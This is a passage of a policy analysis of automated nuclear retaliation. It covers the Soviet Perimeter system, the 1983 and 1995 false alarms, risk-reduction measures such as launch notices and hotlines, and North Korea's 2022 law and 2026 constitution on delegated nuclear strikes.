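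If Hoffman's description is right, Perimeter was a form of predelegation, with automated sensors to trigger it and automated rockets to deliver the launch order. Blair points out that American commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The American arrangement relied more on people and less on equipment than Perimeter did.

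### What Western governments knew, and when

The Soviet Union could not hide the command rockets. The missile-engineering website Missilery.info says that the developers set aside ten for flight tests and were satisfied after seven. During the tests, three types of intercontinental missile launched from operational sites on orders from a command rocket in flight. Engineers had fitted these missiles with extra antennas and new receivers, and later did the same for the whole missile force.

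American intelligence tracked both missiles launched 40 minutes apart in November 1984 but took the launches for a routine test. Soviet forces often tested long-range missiles, and the timing was a clue only to someone who already suspected that one missile might be transmitting orders to the other.

The explanation came from people who knew the system. In the early 1990s Yarynich cautiously passed key details to Blair, according to a 2012 West Hawaii Today article about Yarynich's life. Blair also interviewed other Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important parts of what they told him. He published his account in the New York Times on 8 October 1993. The Independent reported that specialists it had consulted thought his claim unlikely but by no means impossible.

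By then Korobushin and Surikov had already told the Pentagon's contractor about the system, but the public could not read their interviews until the National Security Archive released the contractor's study years later. The Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* presented the interviews as evidence that Washington had misjudged Soviet strategy for decades.

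Senior American officials seem to have missed even the published account. Former top officials at the State Department and the White House told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that they had never heard of Perimeter. In his article for Wired, reposted as Infowarrior's *Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson also describes telling James Woolsey about it, who had been director of the CIA when Blair's piece appeared. So analysts didn't understand the tests they saw, and the published explanation later didn't reach the people who would have advised a president in a crisis.

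### Why the Soviet Union kept its deterrent secret

A threat cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. An American adviser makes this complaint about a fictional Soviet doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost if You Keep it a Secret!* (2009) takes its title from his line.

In Thompson's article, which WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, Yarynich and another interviewee said that Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. Without it, a leader who received a warning of incoming missiles might have felt he had to launch at once, before he lost the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the warning was false, he could switch it off again, and if it was true, retaliation would follow even if he died. Perimeter could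 have this effect only on people who knew about it, as the Soviet leaders did.

Yarynich's explanation fits the design, since Podvig's book also says that planners wanted to guarantee retaliation while keeping the option to cancel it after a false alarm. But it is incomplete, because the system would have reassured Soviet leaders just as much if the Americans had known about it. The General Staff may also have worried that disclosure would help the enemy find and destroy the bunker, the antenna and the small number of command rockets. Soviet officials also kept so much about the military secret that they may never have considered announcing the system.

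The secrecy harmed both sides. It wasted whatever power Perimeter had to deter the attack on the leadership that Soviet planners feared, because American planners could still have believed that such an attack might prevent retaliation. The Americans also didn't know what would trigger the system, so they couldn't have known that cutting the Kremlin's communications would satisfy one of the conditions for a launch.

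### What outsiders can and cannot observe

Perimeter left many physical traces, and a modern equivalent probably would too. But nearly all of these traces would look the same whether a person or a computer gave the final order.

| What can be observed | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flight tests | That one missile can relay launch orders to others | Who or what orders the relay |
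| New communications sites | Buried antennas, hardened bunkers, backup routes | Whether the crew inside can refuse |
| Procurement and refits | New receivers or sensors across the force | What rules the software follows |
| Exercises | Which headquarters takes part, and in what order | Whether wartime settings are the same |
| Published doctrine and law | When the state says it would retaliate | Whether practice matches the text |
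| Defectors and retired officials | The purpose of the system and its trigger | How much they knew, and whether it is still true |
| Intercepted communications | Alerts, test messages, unusual silence | The content of encrypted orders |

A switch to automatic launch could leave almost no trace for outsiders to find, because it may require only a change of software. Surikov's rejected trigger would have used the same rockets, antennas and silos as the system that the Soviet Union is thought to have deployed. An engineer could in principle turn a program that alerts a duty officer into one that launches without him, and satellites would not detect the change. Removing the crew might be noticeable, because a staffed bunker needs shift changes and supplies, but a state could keep the crew in place and take away their power to stop a launch.

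The other is the position of the switch. By Korobushin's account, Perimeter was off in peacetime, so even an agent inside the bunker would have learned only that it could be turned on. Outsiders might get indirect evidence from an alert. According to Podvig's book, the supreme commander would probably authorise this kind of retaliation when he put his forces on full alert. Some signs of an alert are visible, such as mobile missiles leaving their garrisons, submarines going to sea and crews loading bombers. These signs would suggest that the switch might be on, although a government can also raise its alert level without touching the switch.

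### How far a clue should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, helps analysts avoid making too much of a single clue. Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has automated launch. They then detect a test that is four times as likely if the rival has such a system as if it doesn't. Under Bayes' rule, their estimate should rise to about 17 percent.

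Of 1,000 rivals in the same position, 50 would have the system and 950 would not. If such a test occurs in 80 percent of the states with the system and 20 percent of those without it, the analysts will see 40 tests from the first group and 190 from the second. The chance that a given test comes from a state with the system is therefore 40 out of 230, or about 17 percent. In terms of odds, the analysts began at 1 to 19 and multiplied by four to get 4 to 19.

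The estimate has more than tripled, to 17 percent. The system still probably doesn't exist, but the chance that it does is high enough to justify cheap precautions. In the earlier example of a state facing an ultimatum, the target backed down once it gave the coercer's claim a 28 percent chance of being true, so this one clue would not have made it back down. A second clue of the same strength would raise the estimate to 46 percent.

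That calculation is valid only if the clues are independent, and published accounts of Perimeter often are not. By its own account, Podvig's book relies mainly on Blair's work and also on Yarynich's, and Yarynich was one of Blair's informants. Dill (2015) notes in *C3* that even the online copy of Yarynich's book was scanned from one that Blair lent to researchers. An analyst who counted Podvig, Blair and Yarynich as three confirmations would count some of the same testimony more than once.

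The rule also applies when analysts find nothing. If they look for the test and don't see it, their estimate falls from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent. But they would probably miss a hidden software change, so failing to find one should hardly change their estimate.

A leader's public claim to have automated launch is weak evidence, because governments can gain from bluffing. Suppose that 60 percent of governments with automated launch would announce it in a crisis, and that 40 percent of those without it would bluff. An announcement would then be only 1.5 times as likely from a government that has the system as from one that doesn't, so it would raise an estimated 5 percent chance that the system exists to about 7 percent. Governments that have the system may also prefer to stay silent, as the Soviet Union did. If only 30 percent of them would announce it, and the bluffing rate stayed the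 same, an announcement would lower the estimate from 5 percent to about 4 percent. A claim is stronger evidence when it would be hard to fake, for instance when the government announces a demonstration beforehand and outsiders can watch it.

### Russia and China in late 2026

There is good evidence that the Soviet Union built Perimeter's command rockets and reasonable evidence that Russia still has some version of the system. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the Rocket Forces' main staff, said that Russia had modernised Perimeter, according to an Interfax report translated by the blog Russian Defense Policy. Yesin was well informed, but he had left that post more than twenty years earlier. He was also warning the United States not to deploy missiles in Europe, so he had a reason to make Russian retaliation sound certain. Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in 2025 but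 added no technical information.

Whether a person must still give the order is much less certain. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* says that Russia's highest political and military leaders decide on nuclear use, but this describes the normal procedure, not what happens after their deaths. Western analysts sometimes treat the question as settled. Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study of accidental nuclear war, calls the Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. But a system could allow that and still leave the decision to officers in a bunker.

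The evidence for a human in the bunker covers the Soviet design and its condition in the years after the Cold War. It justifies moderate confidence about that period but only low confidence about the modernised system, because nobody has publicly explained what the modernisation changed. None of these accounts shows that Russia has added machine learning to the system.

With China, the main issue is launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The US Defense Department's annual reports describe Chinese early-warning satellites, large ground radars, and training for what the Chinese military calls an "early warning counterstrike". Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping China build a warning system. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found large new fields of missile silos in China. Silos can't move,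 so they give a government a stronger reason to launch before an attack arrives.

Satellites, radars and silos are hard to hide, so we can say that China is very probably building the equipment for launch on warning. We can be confident, but only moderately, that its forces have practised the procedure, because the evidence relies heavily on American intelligence that outsiders can't check. It is less clear whether they are ready to carry it out on an ordinary day.

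None of this is evidence of automated launch. Launch on warning leaves the decision with a human. China's concentration of launch authority in one man could make decapitation more tempting to an enemy, which would give Beijing a reason to want something like Perimeter. That motive alone should only slightly raise an estimate of how likely China is to have automated launch.

### Options for intelligence services

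In peacetime, intelligence services could draw up a standing list of signs to watch for in each nuclear rival and record how much more likely each sign would be if the rival had automated launch. Recording these estimates early makes them harder to inflate during a crisis. The most useful signs may be combinations, such as an unexplained rocket flight followed by the launch of a second missile, or new receivers appearing throughout a missile force soon after such a test. The services should also keep old test data, because later information can help explain it. The tracking records from November 1984 became far more informative once Blair's informants had explained what the missiles were doing.

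Assessments should give separate confidence levels for whether the hardware exists, whether it is switched on, whether a person must give the final order, and whether anyone could stop a launch. An intelligence service might have high confidence that the hardware exists but almost none about the human role, and a minister who hears only that "the system is real" will not know that. Each assessment should also trace its claims to their original sources, so that three reports from one informant are not treated as three independent sources.

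Sharing these judgements with allies before a crisis would make it harder for a coercer to divide them. If Russia announced an automated threat against NATO, and Britain called it a bluff while Germany called it real, Russia could exploit the disagreement. Allies' estimates can differ, but they should know why. Some governments will withhold evidence to protect their sources, in which case an agreed scale of confidence is better than nothing. Governments also need to brief their own officials, since some former White House officials had never heard of Perimeter.

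A government may eventually have to publish what it knows, perhaps to expose a bluff or to warn its own public. So few people understand a nuclear trigger that a single accurate detail could identify the person who revealed it. Blair's article suggests one way to limit this danger. He built his account around a missile test that American intelligence had tracked, and he did not name the Russians who had explained it to him. An intelligence service could likewise base a public version on test dates, flight paths and commercial satellite images, and leave out anything that only an insider could have known. This version would be less persuasive than the full evidence, and the rival would still learn which activities to hide next time. If the finding is only that the system might exist, keeping the source may be worth more than publishing.

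## The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 and how to avoid setting off a rival's system

States may never learn whether a rival has automated its launch process, but they can avoid actions that might set off such a system. Two false alarms show how easily that could happen. In 1983 Soviet satellites gave false warning of American missiles, and in 1995 Russian radar misidentified a research rocket as a submarine-launched missile.

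### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet Union's Oko warning satellites entered service in December 1982. Their long elliptical orbits took them about 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, where they viewed the American missile fields across the edge of the Earth. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain that from this angle a missile's hot exhaust stood out against black space, while the atmosphere absorbed most reflected sunlight.

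Soviet early-warning satellites gave a false alarm shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Forden and colleagues worked out that one satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's sensors. They call this a guess, but it fits with the Soviet investigators reportedly blaming software that misread the signal in difficult lighting.

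The computer reported one missile launch, then four more. According to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, the alarm apparently went automatically all the way up to the General Staff. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, had to assess it. His crew found no fault in the equipment or software, but they couldn't see any launch in the satellite's pictures. Petrov knew the system was new and gave false alarms, and he thought an American attack would involve far more than five missiles. According to RFE/RL, ground radars had not confirmed the launches even minutes later. Petrov reported that the alarm was false.

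The satellites were supposed to give Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning, compared with at most 15 from radar alone, so waiting for radar to confirm the satellite alarm would have used up about half of that time.

Sweeney reports in a newspaper article that Petrov believed his fellow officers would have reported the alarm as a real attack. Podvig thinks the danger was smaller than usually described. In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a "preliminary command", which opened the communication channels for it. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to retaliate. On this account, the alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command that night.

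### A research rocket from Norway

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. It flew towards the North Pole, reached a height of about 1,500 kilometres and crossed the field of view of a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula.

The 1995 rocket happened to look like an American Trident missile on radar. Its third stage burned out below the radar's horizon, then coasted into view behind the rocket, much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage climbed at about the speed and height of a Trident burning its second stage, and the nosecone came off at a similar point. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* says that a Russian computer compared the radar data with its stored profiles and identified the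 rocket as a Trident. The rocket also crossed the path that American land-based missiles would take to Moscow, and a nuclear explosion along that path could have blinded Russian radars before a larger attack.

Russian officers had evidence besides the radar track. Satellites watching the American missile fields showed no launches, and a single missile heading away from Russia made little sense as the start of a war. But the satellites couldn't detect launches from the oceans, so nobody could rule out more Trident launches. Forden and colleagues estimate that missiles fired from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after radar first detected them. Russian leaders reportedly tracked the rocket for about ten minutes before they ended the alert.

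Accounts differ on how far the alert spread. President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his generals. A history page from EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, says that Russian submarine commanders were ordered to prepare for retaliation. But the former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov, quoted in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020), wrote that the alert reportedly never reached launch crews at the missile bases. Podvig doubts that it reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that somebody staged the briefcase scene the next day. Yeltsin had a motive to dramatise, because the war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's reputation as a military power. Podvig told Russia Matters that he would rate the danger at three out of ten. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Russia nearly launched, though it still gives good reason to think that a harmless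 object can match a computer's description of a missile.

Norway's foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994, five weeks before the January 1995 launch, to describe the four-stage rocket and list where each stage would fall. But the scientists had to wait for the right conditions, so the letter covered 27 possible mornings. The ministry also told the embassies that they need not reply, so Norway could not know whether the warning had reached the radar operators. It may have got lost in the Russian bureaucracy, or somebody may have filed it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than those used in the more than 600 earlier launches from Andøya.

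After the flight, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russia had shot the missile down, which, according to the Oslo Nuclear Project, shocked Norwegian officials. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later. Norway has since changed its notification procedures.

### What a fixed rule would have done

Whether an automated system would have fired on either day depends on the rule its designers had chosen. The table compares four possible rules, assuming someone had already switched the system on.

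| Rule for launching | September 1983 | January 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| One type of sensor reports an attack | Fires within minutes of the satellite alarm | Fires when the radar data match a Trident |
| Satellites and radars both report an attack | Doesn't fire: radars see nothing | Doesn't fire: satellites see nothing |
| Sensors report a massive attack | Doesn't fire, if five missiles are below the threshold | Doesn't fire: one rocket |
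| Nuclear explosions at home and lost contact with leaders | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |

A system that needed a warning from only one type of sensor would have fired in both 1983 and 1995. Requiring two types is safer, but in 1995 it would have prevented a response to a real Trident attack, because Russia's satellites couldn't see launches at sea. A designer worried about submarines might therefore accept radar evidence alone for missiles coming from the sea, but a system with that exception would have fired in response to the Norwegian rocket.

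Setting a threshold for the size of an attack turns Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles into a rule, but it doesn't account for his doubts about the equipment. In November 1979 someone at the American warning centre in Colorado mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet strike large enough to pass any sensible threshold. American leaders discovered the mistake by checking the raw satellite data, which showed no launches.

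The Soviet Union had a similar accident in January 1978. A commander at a radar site in the Far East ran a simulated Chinese missile attack without telling his superiors while demonstrating the system to a visiting party official. The alarm reached the General Staff, and the warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact.

People also caught errors in orders. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty command centres of the Soviet rocket forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because the others recognised the mistake. Computers programmed to follow any order in the correct format would have put all of them on alert.

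A system like Perimeter, which is triggered by explosions and silence from the leadership, would not have reacted to the missile warnings in 1983 and 1995. It is dangerous because other kinds of false signal could trigger it.

### RAND's fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an accident and works backwards through the events that could cause it. All of the events joined by an "and" must happen, while only one of those joined by an "or" has to. Barrett drew three of these trees in his RAND study of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia.

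In the tree for false alarms, a launch requires a serious-looking alarm, officers who pass it to the leaders, and leaders who decide to fire. During a crisis, weaker alarms can also lead to a launch if officers can't resolve them before the leaders run out of time. The tree for escalation begins with a conventional war near Russia. American forces unintentionally cross a Russian nuclear threshold, Russia responds with short-range nuclear weapons, and the exchange grows to include strategic ones.

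In the Dead Hand tree, a mistaken launch requires that Russia has a working system, its leaders switch it on because they perceive a crisis, the system registers false signs of attack, and its operator lets the launch proceed. The false signs could come from a terrorist's nuclear bomb or a meteorite exploding near Moscow. A cyberattack or technical failure might cut communications at about the same time. About eight asteroids a year explode with the force of at least a thousand tons of TNT, though very few explode near a capital city.

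To illustrate the tree with invented numbers, suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that Russia switches the system on, a 1 in 1,000 chance of false signs while it is on, and a 3 in 10 chance that the operator lets the launch proceed. Multiplying these gives an annual risk of 6 in a million. Without an operator, the risk is 20 in a million. If foreign interference with Russian networks also makes false signs ten times as likely, the risk rises to 200 in a million.

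The risk in a real crisis is higher than this calculation suggests, because a single event can increase several of the probabilities at once. Other states can still lower some of the probabilities in the tree by giving Russian leaders fewer reasons to switch the system on and by avoiding creating false signs, though they can't put an operator back in the bunker. Good relations would not remove the danger if Russia left the system on all the time.

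### Notice of launches and exercises

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. They send the planned date, launch area and impact area through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, ending its inspections and data exchanges, which Russia had already suspended. The 1988 agreement has no expiry date, and neither it nor a 1989 agreement on advance notice of major bomber exercises depends on New START.

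Neither agreement would have covered the Norwegian rocket, which was not a missile and did not belong to either party. China has no equivalent launch agreement with the United States, although it gave Washington some warning of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in 2024. A broader arrangement could include China and cover research rockets and space launches. The failure in 1995 suggests that whoever sends a launch notice should also ask for an acknowledgement, point out anything unusual about the rocket, and confirm the launch on the day with the centre that runs the radars.

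Advance notice of a test helps only if the people who receive it can act on it. A notice would have no effect on an automated system unless its designers let operators enter exceptions, and the designers might refuse because an enemy could use a false notice to disguise an attack. Notice would mainly help before the system is switched on, because leaders who expect a test have less reason to activate it.

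Governments should also time exercises and tests carefully. In 1983 Soviet leaders worried that Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the use of nuclear weapons, was a cover for an invasion. The Pentagon postponed a test of its Minuteman missile in March 2022, days after Putin raised the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. Such a delay has few drawbacks and is easy for the other side to see. Barrett also warns against putting conventional warheads on ballistic missiles, because radar can't show what a warhead contains.

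States can also help a rival see that no attack is under way. Forden and colleagues describe an American proposal to send filtered satellite data to Moscow, at an estimated cost of $5 million over the first five years. But Russian leaders might not trust data from the country they suspected of attacking them. They might trust their own sensors more, and Barrett suggests that the United States could let Russia place sensors on or near American missile silos.

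Experts disagree about how much this would help. Forden and colleagues argued in 2000 that the decline of Russia's warning network made accidental war more likely. Podvig, who co-wrote that article, took nearly the opposite view in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003), arguing that the Soviet military had never relied on launching on warning and that Russian officers knew the network was failing and could discount its warnings. If a machine made the decision, its designers would have to anticipate these failures. Podvig's argument may also be less reassuring today, because Russian doctrine since 2020 has listed reliable data about a missile attack among the grounds for nuclear use.

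### Hotlines and incident channels

States can use a hotline to explain an event that nobody announced beforehand. Washington and Moscow set up a direct link between their leaders in 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage. Military hotlines are useful because commanders may learn of a stray missile or a failed satellite before their leaders do. In 1971 the two countries agreed to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that might lead to nuclear war.

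Governments that face a possibly automated rival could prepare messages for the most likely accidents, such as a research launch that looks like an attack or a communications failure they did not cause. They would have to send these messages early, because if the rival's leaders lose contact with their forces, they may lose the hotline too, and the officers in a bunker like Perimeter's may have no line to the outside world.

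The rival could use the same link to say that it had switched its system on. According to Podvig, Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode that they would activate in a crisis and announce to the adversary, but the idea did not win enough support. A government that received such a message would need to ask what would trigger the system and who could switch it off.

These measures work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

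In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, with a further exchange due by November. The two governments use different names for the dialogue, so they may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Negotiators could agree in advance that "incident" includes faults in software that handles missile-warning data. They could also name duty officers on each side and test the line regularly. The channel would help the two sides explain accidents to each other, but it would not commit either of them to keeping humans in control of launch decisions.

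### Keeping out of command networks

States have strong reasons to break into a rival's nuclear command system. The Nautilus Institute paper on cyber operations says they want intelligence in peacetime and a way to disable the rival's weapons in war. An American Cold War programme called Canopy Wing was meant to disrupt Soviet control of nuclear and conventional forces. Access might also reveal whether a launch still needs a human decision, which satellites can't show.

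But a state can't use this kind of access to deter anyone, because if it reveals the access, the rival will close it off. Keeping the access secret can make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose one state believes it can disable its rival's missiles, while the rival believes its missiles will work. Both will take a hard line, each expecting the other to back down. The intruder may also be wrong that it can disable the missiles, since command networks have backups and it can't fully rehearse an attack on them.

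Hacking a rival's launch network is risky even if the aim is only to spy. Hackers make mistakes, and a government that finds them in the network can't easily tell spying from sabotage. If it assumes sabotage, it may conclude that an attack on its leaders is coming.

Cutting communications is even more dangerous, because a system like Perimeter could not distinguish leaders isolated by a cyberattack from leaders who had been killed. Barrett adds that just knowing an enemy has weapons for disrupting communications may make operators more likely to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. Such failures can already be misleading. In April 1980, a Soviet radar site near Riga reported about half an hour of powerful interference that turned out to come from the sun.

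Conventional strikes can have the same effect when one network serves both nuclear and conventional forces. Barrett notes that NATO air forces following standard doctrine would attack Russian air defences and command posts early in a war. NATO might intend only to protect its aircraft, but Russian leaders could see an attempt to stop them from using nuclear weapons. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed attacks on sites needed for a nuclear response among the grounds for nuclear use. The United States issued a similar warning about its own command and warning systems in 2018.

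The safest policy is to stay out of a rival's launch networks and leadership communications. A government that still wants to spy on them could ban any tool that might interrupt them and require the head of government to approve each operation. War planners could identify which command posts and satellites also serve nuclear forces, and leave them off target lists unless political leaders decide otherwise. Sparing them would be a military disadvantage, because the same posts may be directing attacks on the planners' own troops. Each state could reduce this problem by separating its nuclear and conventional networks.

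The rival may not believe a promise to keep out. The Nautilus Institute paper questions cyber arms control because such agreements would require states to renounce deception in a field that depends on it. But restraint still reduces the danger of an accidental launch, because a communications link that nobody has attacked is less likely to fail. Barrett objects instead that a state that seems very worried about nuclear accidents may invite nuclear coercion. Governments can reduce that risk by adopting these limits in calm periods.

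## North Korea's law on automatic nuclear retaliation

Unlike the Soviet Union, which kept its arrangements secret, North Korea has published some of its arrangements for retaliating without its leaders. A law of September 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command. North Korea's revised constitution lets the leader, Kim Jong Un, delegate authority over nuclear weapons to a command body. Neither the law nor the constitution mentions a machine. The constitution also doesn't contain the order to strike automatically, although news outlets in several countries reported in May 2026 that it had just been added.

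### What the two texts provide

North Korea's parliament passed the law on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013. The state news agency published it the next day under the title *Law on DPRK's Policy on Nuclear Forces Promulgated* (KCNA, 2022). Article 3 gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons and sets up a command organisation, whose members he appoints, that helps him make and carry out decisions about them. The article also orders automatic nuclear retaliation.

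Article 89 of the constitution gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim, and allows him to delegate authority over their use, according to the English translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*.

| | 2022 law, Article 3 | Revised constitution, Article 89 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" | Kim "may delegate authority over the use of nuclear weapons" |
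| Condition | An attack endangers the nuclear command system | None stated |
| Who acts | Unstated, but under an "operation plan decided in advance" | "A state nuclear command body" |
| Obligatory? | Yes | No |
| Published | By Pyongyang in September 2022 | By Seoul in May 2026 and Pyongyang in November 2026 |

Neither provision lists Kim's death as a trigger. If he died of a heart attack, the order in Article 3 would not apply, because nobody would have attacked the command system. If missiles hit his command posts and he survived, the order could apply even though he could still give orders himself.

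### How the press merged them

South Korea's Unification Ministry released the constitution on 6 May 2026, and the next day Kwon (2026), in *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers*, reported Article 89 correctly. South Korea's intelligence service also briefed officials that week, and news reports then began to confuse the constitution with the law on automatic retaliation. An AFP-credited story, ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), reported that North Korea had amended its constitution to launch missiles automatically if a foreign attack killed or incapacitated Kim. IBTimes UK's *Launch to Whom?* quoted the order for an automatic strike and attributed it to a "revised Article 3", but Article 3 of the constitution is about citizenship.

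The quoted words were more than three years old, having appeared in an AFP report that SpaceWar carried on 9 September 2022. The confusion may have come from the intelligence briefing, which seems to have covered both texts. Bulin's article, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, distinguishes the two in its body, but its headline puts the automatic strike in the constitution.

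The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) mistakenly says at one point that Kim "should" delegate. Its own translation of Article 89 has "may", which lets Kim keep launch authority to himself until he dies.

North Korea posted the text of its revised constitution on its Naenara website on 10 November, according to *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026). *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) dates the posting to 11 November and cites a South Korean newspaper's finding that the text matches the version Seoul had obtained. We can therefore be confident about what Article 89 provides, but we know much less about how North Korea would carry it out.

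### What "automatically" most likely means

The closest reading of the 2022 law is 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by a website that specialises in North Korea. Its authors had just finished a study of five ways in which Kim could make sure that a launch order outlived him:

- an "automatic" model, in which commanders receive an order that he has prepared or recorded in advance;
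- devolution to a named successor;
- delegation of the details after he has decided to launch;
- predelegation of the launch decision itself;
- a hybrid that gives some units more freedom than others.

They concluded that the law largely adopts the automatic model. They read "automatically" to mean that officers would send a prepared order to launch the available weapons at targets chosen beforehand. The wording reminded them of Perimeter, but they took the command organisation's role in the "whole course" of a decision as a sign that humans remain involved. They admitted that this role is hard to reconcile with a plan decided in advance, and thought surviving leaders were probably not meant to reconsider the order.

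Other experts also expect people to carry out the launch. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N Korea nuclear*, analyst Ankit Panda thought the law might mean that a senior official would authorise strikes if Kim were killed. Park Won-gon, a professor in Seoul, told Kwon that Article 89 could let a response "proceed automatically" if Kim could not decide, but a delegated command body would still consist of people.

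There is no public evidence that North Korea has a machine that can launch nuclear weapons. *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, by Kim Sang-bae (November 2026), describes military AI that runs on old or consumer-grade processors and analyses reconnaissance images, tracks targets and controls drones. It also reports demonstrations with rocket launchers and cruise missiles, but none of this amounts to a system that decides on nuclear use. According to the 38 North article, North Korea might store warheads and missiles at separate sites under the automatic model. If so, soldiers would have to bring them together before any computer could fire them.

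The most plausible reading is therefore a standing order to officers, though confidence in it is only moderate. The Nautilus Institute's *DPRK's NC3 System*, written before the 2022 law, found that Pyongyang had officially declared nothing about its nuclear command and control. The two provisions published since then don't describe any equipment, and a software change could go unnoticed, as with Perimeter.

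Experts disagree about whether Article 89 changed anything. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only publicises existing plans, and that the 2022 law already allowed for devolved authority. The Institute for the Study of War counts the article as North Korea's first mention of delegation. The institute has some support from the 2022 analysis, which found nothing in the law about passing launch authority to a successor. An order written in advance leaves the decision with Kim, whereas delegation lets somebody else make it. But Kim may have privately given officers that authority years ago, so a change in the published text is weak evidence of a change in practice.

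### Why it matters that officers would carry out the order

An officer told that Kim is dead can ask for confirmation, wait for a second source or refuse to fire. Outsiders can also tell him that no attack has taken place. A machine could do these things, or respond to such a message, only if its designers had provided for it.

Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, doubts that the officers would hold back. Flash's *Εντολή Κιμ να πατηθεί το κουμπί των πυρηνικών σε περίπτωση που δολοφονηθεί*, a Greek article based on the Telegraph's reporting, quotes him as saying that they would feel obliged to retaliate now that the constitution requires it. Article 89 contains no such requirement, so his argument would have to rest on the 2022 law. He may still be right about officers whom Kim has chosen for their loyalty.

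Seoul and Washington could tell these officers beforehand that units which hold their fire will be spared. But according to the 2022 analysis, Kim has replaced his senior commanders far more often than his father or grandfather did, a sign that he distrusts them. If he heard foreign governments urging his officers to disobey, he might trust the officers even less and look for a way to launch without them. It would be safer to prepare the message but send it only in an emergency.

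### Iran, and what Pyongyang has said

North Korea's parliament revised the constitution on 23 March 2026. Bulin calls the changes a likely response to two events earlier that year. American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and on 28 February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military officials. Lankov told IBTimes UK that the North Koreans "must now be terrified" after seeing how quickly the strikes killed much of Iran's leadership.

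This is a reasonable guess about their mood, but the dates don't establish that Iran caused the change. The order for automatic retaliation predates Khamenei's death by more than three years. Article 89's sentence on delegation may predate it too, because the text Seoul released combines three rounds of amendments made since September 2023 (Oh, 2026, *Consolidating Kim's Rule*).

Kim's remarks to parliament in March do not explain Article 89. *North Korea's Kim Jong Un doubles down on nuclear program* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that he vowed to "firmly consolidate our status as a nuclear-armed state" and called South Korea the "most hostile" enemy. The 2022 law is more revealing, because it publicly lists attacks on the leadership and the nuclear command among the grounds for nuclear use. Outsiders infer that North Korea fears such an attack more since Khamenei's death, and they are probably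 right.

### South Korean and American plans to strike the leadership

South Korea has no nuclear weapons and relies on a "three-axis" system of conventional forces. Nam explains in *Can South Korea's missile command deter a nuclear North?* that Kill Chain would strike when there are signs of an impending missile attack, missile defence would intercept any missiles the North still fired, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would attack the North's nuclear command after a nuclear strike. Nam, who used to run South Korea's defence research agency, writes that some South Korean cruise missiles can hit a command post's window from over 1,000 kilometres away.

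According to Al Jazeera's Arabic-language history of these plans, *هل تبدأ الحرب بين الكوريتين قريبا؟* (2026), South Korea announced Kill Chain in 2013 and the punishment plan after North Korea's September 2016 nuclear test. It also created a special unit to find and target North Korea's leaders.

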